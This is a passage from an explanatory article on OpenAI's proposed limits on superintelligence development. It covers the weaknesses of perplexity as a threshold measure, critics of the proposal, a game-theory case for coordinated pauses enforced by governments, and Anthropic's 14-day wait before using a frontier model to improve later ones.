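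Faisal points out, as Pachocki does himself, that labs can't easily compare their perplexity scores with each other's, and that the scores leave out improvements from methods like written reasoning. To illustrate the first problem, suppose two labs' models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 800. One lab splits the file into 1,000 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.8 and its perplexity is 2.2. The other splits it into 800 longer tokens, so its loss per token is 1.0 and its perplexity is 2.7. Under a shared limit of 2.3, the first lab would have to stop while the second could continue, even though their models predict equally well.

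Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the labs would also have to use the same text. OpenAI's published figures come from its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. A public text would let outsiders check the figures, but it might have been in the models' training data.

Perplexity also doesn't measure how a model compares with people, although the limits are supposed to be relative to people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that even fairly small models of the time predicted the next token better than humans did. By this measure, AI had overtaken people by 2022, when it was still much worse than they were at most work. Developers would therefore need a different measure to decide how far ahead is too far.

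The proposal's capability thresholds are a partial trigger, but the first has no number, and "sufficient safeguards" is not yet defined. Constantin reports that the post doesn't specify who would check whether labs comply or what would happen to one that didn't, and Faisal adds that it has no timetable. The post is strongest on the consequence, where Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. No earlier commitment went this far, but somebody would still have to decide when a plan gives up human control.

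### Critics and the case for shared rules

The writer Stephen Downes, commenting on OpenAI's post, called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". This is a fair description of the proposal's effect so far, because nobody has set a limit for developers to obey. But it is too harsh on the idea itself, since a limit can change and still be binding. Governments raise and lower speed limits, and drivers still have to obey them.

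Landymore made fun of Altman for worrying about the speed of AI when, as head of one of the biggest AI labs, he could do something about it. OpenAI replies that it did act, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that companies need shared rules so that the careful ones don't fall behind. According to Siddiqui, Altman had told staff at a meeting earlier that month about the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with other labs.

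Game theory supports this argument. Suppose two labs each gain 3 if both pause, but only 1 if both continue, because racing is dangerous. If only one continues, it gains 4 and the other gains 0. Whatever the other lab does, a lab gains 1 more by continuing than by pausing. So both continue, even if neither is reckless, and each gains 1 instead of 3.

In the same example, an agreement to pause doesn't change any of the numbers by itself. But if an enforcer imposed a penalty of 2 for continuing, a lab that continued alone would gain only 2, less than the 3 it would get by pausing too. Labs that expect to deal with each other for years might keep to the agreement without a formal penalty, since each can threaten to resume if the other cheats. But they would need a reliable way to detect cheating, and private perplexity scores don't provide one.

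A government could carry out the inspections and impose the penalty. It could also make the agreement lawful, since rivals that agree among themselves to limit what they make may violate antitrust law. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, as Constantin notes, but Faisal points out that the November post doesn't mention government involvement. The post leaves "society" to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and in June 2025 Altman had likewise left the broad bounds to society. When OpenAI called in 2023 for people around the world to decide such bounds democratically, it admitted, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism".

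The wish for shared rules could also become an excuse not to stop, because a company that will stop only if everyone else does may never have to. OpenAI's two pauses are evidence against this, as is Pachocki's statement that the company will hold back scaling on its own if necessary. But OpenAI could make that promise easier to check, without waiting for anyone else, by publishing its own first limit and letting the board's safety committee decide whether the company has met the conditions for going past it.

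On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, Landymore reports. Outsiders can understand that rule, and perhaps eventually check it. Amodei acknowledged that the wait is much shorter than the 60 days he had previously called for.
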